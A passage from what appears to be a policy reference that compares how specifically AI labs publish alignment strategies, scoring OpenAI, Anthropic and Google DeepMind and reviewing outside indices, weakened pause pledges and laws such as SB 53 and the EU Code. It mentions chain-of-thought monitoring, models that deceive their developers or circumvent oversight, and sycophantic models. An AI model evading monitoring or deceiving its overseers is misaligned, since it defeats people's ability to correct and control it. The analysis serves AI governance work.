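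Meta gives example thresholds for a model's behaviour. Once a model has the basic abilities, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misalignment in agents. If the second figure is the rate of misbehaviour, as it appears to be, a model could misbehave in half the test cases and still meet the threshold. Meta says it may revise both numbers.

Meta also weakened the framework's response to a model at the critical threshold, which until April was "Stop". It is now "Develop with Mitigations", which lets Meta continue if validated safeguards reduce the risk enough. Like OpenAI's 2025 framework, Meta's does not describe how the company would change its alignment methods if they stopped working. It passes the questions on authorship, future systems, and being public and current, but fails the other two.

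Meta has promised a model specification that covers accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and says it will report how well its models comply. It already publishes reports on individual models, such as the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). Specifications and model reports are useful, but neither is an alignment strategy.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written more about the long term. His *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) promised to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models to release openly, but it is short and names no methods. *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) went further and proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, he argues that no technology can align with everyone's values at once because those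 values conflict. He proposes giving everyone their own superintelligence so that people and institutions keep each other in check.

Zuckerberg is right that nobody can build an AI that serves everyone's opposing interests, but his proposal still requires each person's AI to do what that person wants. Researchers don't know how to guarantee this part of alignment for very capable systems. If the AIs all shared a flaw from their training, giving one to everybody would spread the flaw. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised him for turning AI safety into a question of who has power, when the more basic question is whether people can control the systems at all.

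In September, Zuckerberg suggested that the market would address much of the alignment problem. He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their intentions, so labs that neglect alignment will fall behind, and that the threat of lawsuits gives labs another reason to be careful. Kanchwala's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* reports that Zuckerberg also pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by several months to improve safety and security.

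The market argument works best for failures that customers notice, but a model that tells people what they want to hear might sell very well. Customers also can't punish a lab for a misaligned model that it uses only internally, and Meta's framework treats loss of control as about equally likely whether a model is used internally or released.

Zuckerberg's most concrete statement was that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement. That could become a real safety commitment if Meta published the figures, though a company of its size could still do a great deal of self-improvement with the remaining computing power.

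Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds much more worried about control. He wrote on X in November that he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He also urged the industry to leave its "default path". *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to give priority to safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress.

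Wang's post on X is not company strategy, but he oversees model testing and approves releases under Meta's framework. Meta also said in August that its board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026). An official could ask Meta whether the board's criteria will reflect Wang's concern, and what limits on self-improvement Wang would consider enough.

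### xAI and Mistral

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, so a search should cover both companies. Its nearest document is the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It sets numerical thresholds for a few risks and allows for shutting a system down completely while xAI develops a more targeted response. That is a response to an emergency, and it does not explain how xAI would align a more capable model.

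The Future of Life Institute found signs that xAI had begun to engage with the subject in 2025, but no progress since. It found no plan for monitoring models that xAI uses internally and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It counted no technical safety papers from xAI through May 2026, compared with 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta. A low count doesn't prove that a lab does no safety research, but it leaves fewer papers that could contain a strategy.

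Mistral, the leading French lab, had not even published a safety framework by June, although it had promised to when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The institute found no safety papers from Mistral either. Signing the shared commitments fails the test because their text is the same for every signatory and does not describe how Mistral would align its models.

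### The Chinese labs

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, told the Future of Life Institute in its 2025 survey answer that it did not yet have an explicit strategy for existential risk from AGI but was developing one. By the 2026 survey it had an internal strategy. The institute had found no public version by 3 June, though one may have been published since.

In its other survey answers, Z.ai says its safety centre has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. But it also says it has formal risk management for scheming and AI research abilities in the models it uses internally, and that it monitors those models live. It agrees that models should reason in ways people can understand. A strategy could well include all of this, and Z.ai could publish it without revealing much. The company has already said that it has a strategy, so an official can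 ask for it.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have published less. The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misaligned tendencies in its models, and counted four safety papers from the company. It found none from DeepSeek, though DeepSeek releases versions of its models saved partway through training, which helps outside researchers. Neither company had a public safety framework or a plan for monitoring its internal models.

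DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all signed the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a Chinese industry pledge last updated in July 2025. The same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes "red lines" that AI systems must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and it covers loss of control. It is a good guide to what Chinese safety researchers think developers should do, but it contains no statement from any of the three companies about what they will do themselves.

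### Companies that the index does not cover

The Future of Life Institute did not assess Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Safe Superintelligence or Moonshot, so their absence from its index does not mean they have no strategy.

Microsoft's best-known document is *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), an essay on the company's site by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. He wants to build very capable AI that always serves people, aimed at particular problems such as medical diagnosis and kept within limits. The essay implies that this approach is safer, since a system with a narrower job and less autonomy should be easier to contain. But he treats containing and aligning a superintelligence as an unsolved problem, and he describes the AI he wants in much more detail than how to build it. The essay alone is not an alignment strategy. Microsoft also has a safety framework, one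 of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues reviewed.

Amazon and Nvidia have published safety frameworks too. An official could read those first, then look for papers or executive statements that explain how either company would align more capable models.

Safe Superintelligence has an unusually strong reason to publish, since its goal is to build safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. In its founding statement, the company says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but does not say how it would measure whether safety was ahead or what it would do if safety fell behind.

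Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, needs a search from scratch, in both Chinese and English.

### Reasons for silence

Z.ai has given the most direct explanation. It told the Future of Life Institute that the field is developing rapidly and that there are "still many uncertainties" about the solutions. That is true, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same uncertainties and have published anyway. A lab can date its strategy, say which parts are uncertain and revise it later. If Z.ai's strategy is good enough to guide its staff, it is probably good enough for outsiders to criticise.

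The institute accuses the Chinese labs of "complete passivity" for leaving the problem to their government. This is the institute's interpretation, and Z.ai gave a different answer. The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) calls for strictly preventing any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. But the institute found no binding rules or technical standards in China that apply to such risks, so a lab that waits for government instructions has a goal but no method for achieving it.

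Mistral's leaders seem to doubt that frontier AI poses much of a problem. The institute says they consistently downplay its risks and sometimes dismiss them. A lab with this view could still publish a short document explaining why it expects its future models to remain controllable and what evidence would change its mind. That would be more useful to a government than nothing, and others could check the reasoning.

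Open release is another possible substitute for a strategy. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that openly released models are safer because many people can examine them and no single company controls them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though the institute does not report any of them giving this as their approach to alignment. Open weights help outsiders find problems, but a lab can't recall downloaded copies or monitor most of them. Meta accepts that it must plan for people retraining an open model to behave differently. Open release therefore makes it more important to get alignment right beforehand.

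Secrecy is the hardest reason to assess from outside. Meta leaves some details of its threat scenarios out of its framework while it works out how to balance transparency with security, and it redacts trade secrets from its reports on models. Security and trade secrecy are good reasons to withhold the steps of an attack or a valuable training technique, but they do not explain why a lab couldn't publish its main assumptions or say what it would do if its methods failed.

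## Comparing the strategies for specificity

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published enough about alignment to compare in detail. None of their documents passes all five yes/no questions, so this table lists the newest one from each company that comes closest.

| Lab | Document | Date | Signed by | Length | Redactions | Kept up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *An Alien Mind* | 6 September 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | One essay | None announced | A separate proposal followed on 30 November |
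| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap, read with version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 October and 8 July 2026 | The company | About 2,600 words for the roadmap | Yes | Yes, with a dated log and an archive of old goals |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | 30 researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg | More than 100 pages | None announced | No known revision in 20 months |

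OpenAI's November proposal is newer than *An Alien Mind*, but it is mainly about limiting how capable AI systems become, not aligning them. More than a third of Anthropic's public roadmap is a change log, which Anthropic keeps carefully enough to record the correction of a mistyped deadline.

The scores below cover everything current that each lab has issued as a company, since scoring one document per lab would be unfair to a lab that spreads its strategy over several. They also cover company decisions that each lab's leaders have announced, but not essays that employees wrote in a personal capacity.

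### The scale and the scores

The scale is this reference's own. It has eight lines, each worth 0 to 2 points:

- **0:** a reader finds nothing current on the subject.
- **1:** a reader finds something, but it is partial or too vague to check.
- **2:** the lab is specific enough that an outsider could later tell whether it had done what it promised, or had been wrong.

This comparison counts only material about alignment, so Anthropic's security goals get no credit for having target dates. "Resources" means money, staff or computing power for the lab's own alignment work. That excludes the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research.

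| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods named | **2.** *An Alien Mind* covers two classes of training technique, chain-of-thought monitoring and an automated researcher | **1.** The roadmap has AI searching central records for misbehaviour. The fuller list in *Core Views* dates from 2023 | **2.** The 2025 paper explains amplified oversight, robust training and monitoring step by step |
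| Assumptions stated | **1.** Monitoring depends on never rewarding the reasoning itself. The belief that alignment research is easier to check than to do dates from 2022 | **1.** *Core Views* has three scenarios, but the roadmap doesn't identify which one Anthropic now thinks it is in | **2.** The paper lists five assumptions and defends each |
| Dated milestones | **0.** The four-year goal of 2023 lapsed with the Superalignment team, and the current strategy has no dated alignment goal | **1.** "Eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027, which is only partly about alignment | **0.** The paper is "a roadmap rather than a solution" and sets no deadlines |
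| Measurable success | **1.** OpenAI evaluates monitorability but sets no passing level | **1.** Anthropic reports how well models fit the constitution but sets no passing level | **1.** The paper defines how good a judgment oversight should produce, but not how to measure it |
| Failure signs with a stated response | **1.** If monitoring weakens, OpenAI will withhold scaling "as needed" | **1.** If alignment proves unsolvable, Anthropic will warn others, but it doesn't specify the evidence | **1.** A failed stress test would rule out relying on an assumption. There is no response for a model the lab can't oversee |
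| Resources | **0.** The pledge of 20% of computing power ended with Superalignment, and the current strategy has no figure | **1.** Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff away from capabilities, many of them to alignment, but gave no total | **0.** The paper commits none |
| Named responsible person | **1.** Pachocki signs the essay, and a survey answer names the head of alignment, but neither makes anyone answerable for the result | **2.** The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and approves each Risk Report with the chief executive | **0.** The paper has 30 authors and puts nobody in charge |
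| Systems beyond human ability | **1.** OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, without numbers | **1.** *Core Views* covers systems nobody can control, but the roadmap stops at AI that automates top research teams | **1.** Oversight might work for systems moderately beyond people. The paper defers superintelligence |
| **Total out of 16** | **7** | **9** | **7** |

No lab scores 2 for measurable success, signs of failure or systems beyond human ability, which are probably the three subjects a government would most want to know about.

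Measurable success was the hardest criterion to score. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards now include evaluations of monitorability. It also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, which its strategy is meant to prevent. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. This disclosure lets outsiders compare what the lab did with what it said it would do. But to score 2, OpenAI would need to say how much monitorability is enough.

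Anthropic used to be closer to a 2. The alignment goal it retired in October, archived in *Previous goals* (2026), includes a long-term aim that serious violations of the constitution should be rare in real use or require a jailbreak. The aim didn't define "rare" numerically and covered only violations that Claude itself could detect, but it described a result, whereas most of the goal described procedures.

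The archive also shows that Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the goal that relied on testing behaviour and moderate confidence in those that used interpretability. Stating confidence levels earns no points on any of the eight lines, although it helps a reader judge whether a missed goal was due to bad luck or bad planning. If Anthropic had replaced the goal with an equally detailed one, it would score 2 for methods, 2 for dated milestones and 11 overall.

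### How the weights change the order

Adding up the lines gives a named official the same weight as a list of methods, which few readers would agree with. A researcher judging whether the strategy could work might give methods and assumptions triple weight. A regulator who wants to hold the lab to its commitments might give double weight to dates, measures, resources and the responsible person.

| Weighting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Maximum |
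|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines equal | 7 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Methods and assumptions × 3 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Dates, measures, resources and responsible person × 2 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 24 |

Google DeepMind ranks first under the researcher's weights and last under the regulator's. OpenAI ranks first only under an odd set of weights, in which methods count for more than dates, resources and the responsible person combined, and the responsible person counts for more than assumptions.

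The gaps are also small enough that a few judgments could close them. Giving Anthropic's three scenarios full marks for assumptions would raise its score to 10, and requiring a named individual instead of a post would bring it back to 9. An official writing to a lab should quote the individual lines, such as "you have set no date", because the lab can't act on a total score alone.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

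The best-known outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, covers much more than alignment strategies. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise and could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

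Strategy is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain. The others are monitoring of models used inside the company, published safety research, and support for outside researchers. The strategy indicator is broad and includes how a company would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize power, and how it would share the benefits if AI replaced people at work.

On the scorecard in the institute's full report, Anthropic and OpenAI got the top grade in this domain, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The institute's two-page summary and web page both state that "No company exceeds C-", which is true but sounds as if at least one company got a C-.

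OpenAI's overall grade has a similar problem, appearing as a C on the scorecard and a C+ in a passage of the full report. The C is correct, because OpenAI averaged 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale.

Even the D+ is weak evidence of how specific the strategies are. According to the institute, the top three labs scored higher than the rest only because they had stronger research records and did more to support outside researchers. A lab could therefore raise its grade by publishing more papers without making its plans any clearer.

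As Axios pointed out, the institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. The campaigning directly affects at least one part of the index, since one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Neither indicator counts towards the existential safety grade.

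Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, because businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about controls against misuse in a particular product, but it doesn't explain how Mistral would align a much more capable model before release.

Much of the material scored above appeared after the index closed. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which sets out OpenAI's plan, was published on 8 June, after the reviewers had received their evidence on 3 June. (Press reports called it *Built to benefit everyone*.) The introduction to the index does cite a 2026 piece by the same two people, presumably this one. The reviewers also graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, two versions behind the current one. They could not have seen *An Alien Mind*, the retirement of Anthropic's alignment goal, Google's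 October report on Gemini 4 Argon, or the November announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic. The next edition could easily move OpenAI up and Anthropic in either direction.

### The study of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, is narrower and more exact. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI read only the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them.

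Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The weakest part of the companies' safeguards was assurance processes, the study's term for evidence that a model won't cause harm even though it is able to. This part is the closest to alignment, and its median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest on it, with 30%.

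| Lab | Specificity of strategy, out of 16 | Index, existential safety | Index, overall | Framework study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | D+ | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 7 | D+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 7 | D | C | 20% |
| Meta | Not scored | F | D+ | 21% |

Meta does slightly better than Google DeepMind in the framework study but much worse in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their study's focus on explicit commitments. Meta had described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind gives a much fuller account of alignment in its 2025 paper, which the study left out because it isn't a safety framework.

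The study's 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The study discloses this and includes the reasoning behind its scores, so readers can check whether G42's score was generous.

The two assessments aren't fully independent either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decided the grades. When the index and the study agree that a framework is weak, their agreement rests partly on the same evidence.

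### Pledges to pause

A pledge is not very specific if the lab can withdraw it once it becomes inconvenient, so a lab's record on past promises helps readers judge its new ones. The Future of Life Institute found that four labs had weakened their commitments to pause.

| Lab | Earlier wording | Later wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind | Since February 2026, to delay "as needed", but only while it believes it has a significant lead | The risk depends on several developers, so strong measures by one company alone could be counterproductive |
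| OpenAI | To deploy only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Since April 2025, to halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | None reported, though the new clause points to competition |
| Google DeepMind | In version 1.0, "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Since version 3.0, no commitment | None reported |
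| Meta | "Stop" at the Critical threshold and "Do not release" at the High one | Since April 2026, "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | None reported |

The evidence of a retreat is clearest for Google DeepMind, because the institute compared the same promise across versions and found that "would" became "may" and then disappeared. It is weaker for OpenAI, because the institute compared an old rule about deployment with a new one about development, which are different promises. OpenAI's clause about competitors is better evidence.

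The retreat is also less sudden than the index suggests, because only Anthropic and Meta changed their wording between the December 2025 edition and the next one, seven months later. In December, the institute credited OpenAI with a commitment to pause based on the April 2025 framework, but in the next edition it treated the same framework as a step backwards. The December edition also credited Google DeepMind with a pause commitment from version 2.0, although version 3.0, which had none, had come out in September.

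The older pledges were also less firm than people remember. Even before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development. Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause, and Meta's applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could have released Meta from it.

Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. This overstates the position of Google DeepMind and Meta, whose documents still set conditions on releasing a dangerous model. The criticism fits Anthropic better, since its policy allows it to go ahead on the grounds that competitors are just as dangerous.

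Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but the new wording is much harder to check. In 2023 an outsider could at least ask whether Anthropic had the safety procedures that its policy required. Now the answer depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead over competitors, which only Anthropic knows. Reviewers for the index thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A rule that depends on competitors becomes weaker each time one of them relaxes its own rules.

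Williams and Freund list some promises as applying regardless of what competitors do. One is to pursue the relevant roadmap goals once a model can automate research and development. The roadmap no longer includes its main alignment goal, so this promise currently requires very little alignment work.

Anthropic did publish its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made without clear justification. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates".

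xAI provides the most worrying example. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but it didn't publish one.

Small differences in wording can mislead even careful readers about what a lab has promised. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI "commits" to fully shutting down a dangerous system, but Stelling and colleagues quote the same framework as stating that xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system. Anyone comparing labs should quote the verb from the original document.

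### Whether the scores reward good writing

A lab could earn a high score by hiring a good writer. Stelling and colleagues concede that they measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that a careful company with sparse documents could score below a careless one with detailed documents. The institute likewise has to assume that companies tell it the truth. The scale used here has both weaknesses.

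Events in 2026 support the objection. When OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic delayed training in November, each company was more cautious than its documents required. In 2025, by contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

Scoring can also discourage the openness it is meant to reward. Anthropic looks bad in October because it had published a goal, which made it visible when the goal was retired. Google DeepMind has never set a dated alignment goal in its strategy, so it could not miss one. A scale that deducted points for missed goals would discourage labs from setting any, so this one gives credit for a current goal and removes that credit when the goal is no longer current, with no further penalty.

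Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the wording matters much. He complains that neither the roadmap's "public goals" nor what Anthropic calls commitments are really commitments. He found the roadmap mostly very high level, though with some good details. He thinks the most important parts of the policy are the duties to keep publishing Risk Reports and to maintain a roadmap, and the rules on who can veto a big advance in capabilities.

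That is a good argument for giving more weight to procedures, but specificity is still useful. A Risk Report that must discuss missed goals is useful only if the goals were clear enough to tell whether the lab met them. Specific documents are also easier to criticise on their merits, because reviewers can't object to methods a lab hasn't named. One of the institute's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", and another argued that alignment is an inadequate main strategy, since sycophantic models can harm people by being too eager to please.

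Labs could still game the scale with trivial promises, such as a date for publishing a blog post. The definition of a 2 is meant to prevent this by requiring a claim that an outsider could later find to be false. OpenAI could gain four points by publishing a minimum level of monitorability, what it will do if a model falls below that level, and the share of its computing power it devotes to alignment. Publishing these would let OpenAI's staff, its competitors and any interested government notice if the company later ignored its own limit, though it would not immediately make its models safer.

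## What laws in force already make labs publish

No law in force requires a lab to publish an alignment strategy. The closest is California's SB 53, which since 1 January 2026 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union asks developers for more information about their future models than either state does, but lets them give most of it to regulators privately.

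| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
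| What they must write | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model |
| What the public sees | The framework and the model reports | The same, plus a list of the companies that filed statements | Summaries of both, where necessary |
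| What they may withhold | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety | The same | Similar material, from the public versions |
| Who checks | The attorney general enforces the law, but no agency has to review the frameworks | A new state office, with the attorney general suing for most breaches | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

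### California's SB 53

SB 53 puts developers in two classes. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of companies under common control. Google's revenue therefore counts for Google DeepMind, and SpaceX's for xAI. A lab with no products and no high-revenue affiliate would not be "large", however much computing power it used.

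A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the subjects, and the right-hand column is an assessment of what a reader could learn about alignment from each.

| Subject the framework must cover | What it could reveal about alignment |
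|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Little, until there are accepted standards for alignment |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how the lab tests for them | Which abilities would make the lab worry about losing control |
| Mitigations based on the results of those tests | Possibly training methods, though limits on access would also count |
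| Review of tests and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | How the lab decides that a model is safe enough to use |
| Use of outside assessors | Whether outsiders test for misalignment |
| Updates to the framework | What would make the lab change its approach |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Nothing |
| Critical safety incidents | How the lab would notice and respond to a model that deceived it |
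| Internal governance | Who has to make sure that all this happens |
| Risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | What the lab would do about a misaligned model on its own computers |

The word "approaches" sets a low standard. A lab that honestly described a weak approach to each subject would probably comply. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety or require specific mitigations.

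The framework deals only with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

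The law therefore explicitly includes loss of control. But because it requires a single incident, it leaves out gradual loss of control, which Google DeepMind's strategy also leaves out. A lab whose leaders thought loss of control was far-fetched could also argue that the risk was not "foreseeable and material", and say very little about it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

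A developer must report on a model only once it makes the model available to someone else. For models it uses internally, a large developer must instead send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. That is unfortunate for anyone interested in alignment, because labs use their most capable models internally first and would also do automated alignment research internally.

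Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to give the state an unredacted copy.

The law is weakest at checking compliance. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, but neither has to judge whether a framework covers the ten subjects properly. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the law's penalties. Enforcement may depend heavily on reports from staff who work on safety incidents. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, and large developers must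 also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments brought the act into line with California's SB 53, so New York is already an example of California's influence on other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

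Most of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 word for word, including the ten subjects and the definition of catastrophic risk. The differences mostly favour the regulator. The act requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The RAISE Act doesn't define "in detail", but the phrase gives New York a basis for rejecting a framework that is too vague to be useful.

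New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a new office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York office must also approve any developer's request to report on internal use less often than every three months.

Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years and help pay for the office's work. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no safety information. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and it can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

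The act's last substantive section is its most promising for alignment strategies. It authorises the office to write regulations and says the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. Alignment strategies are not among them, but the act says the list is not exhaustive. New York might therefore be able to ask for a strategy without passing another law, though a developer would surely argue that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose it.

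### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider's revenue doesn't matter. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act itself makes providers publish a summary of their training data, but this doesn't cover how they will align their models.

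The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office in another way that it meets the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

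Signatories write a framework for managing systemic risk and a separate report on each model. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter names misalignment with human intentions or values as a possible cause of loss of control, which neither American law does.

The chapter also requires more planning for future risks than the American laws do. A signatory generally divides each risk into tiers, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. In the report on a model, it must describe how it intends the model to behave and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would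 no longer hold.

These are close to the questions about assumptions and failure that labs answer worst in their own strategies. But labs send these answers to the AI Office. They only have to publish summaries of the framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can first remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. This may be why the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Mistral in June 2026, almost a year after Mistral signed.

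An official in an EU country should therefore start by asking the AI Office which of a lab's documents it holds. An official elsewhere could ask the lab for the same documents, since the lab has already written them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models, for which the government has also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry, but they don't have to publish them. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

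China requires companies to assess the security of public chatbots that could influence opinion and to register them with the authorities. These rules mainly cover content and data. China has no binding rules on loss of control, as the Future of Life Institute found. Neither country therefore makes a lab explain how it would align a more capable model.

### Whether any of these laws reaches future systems

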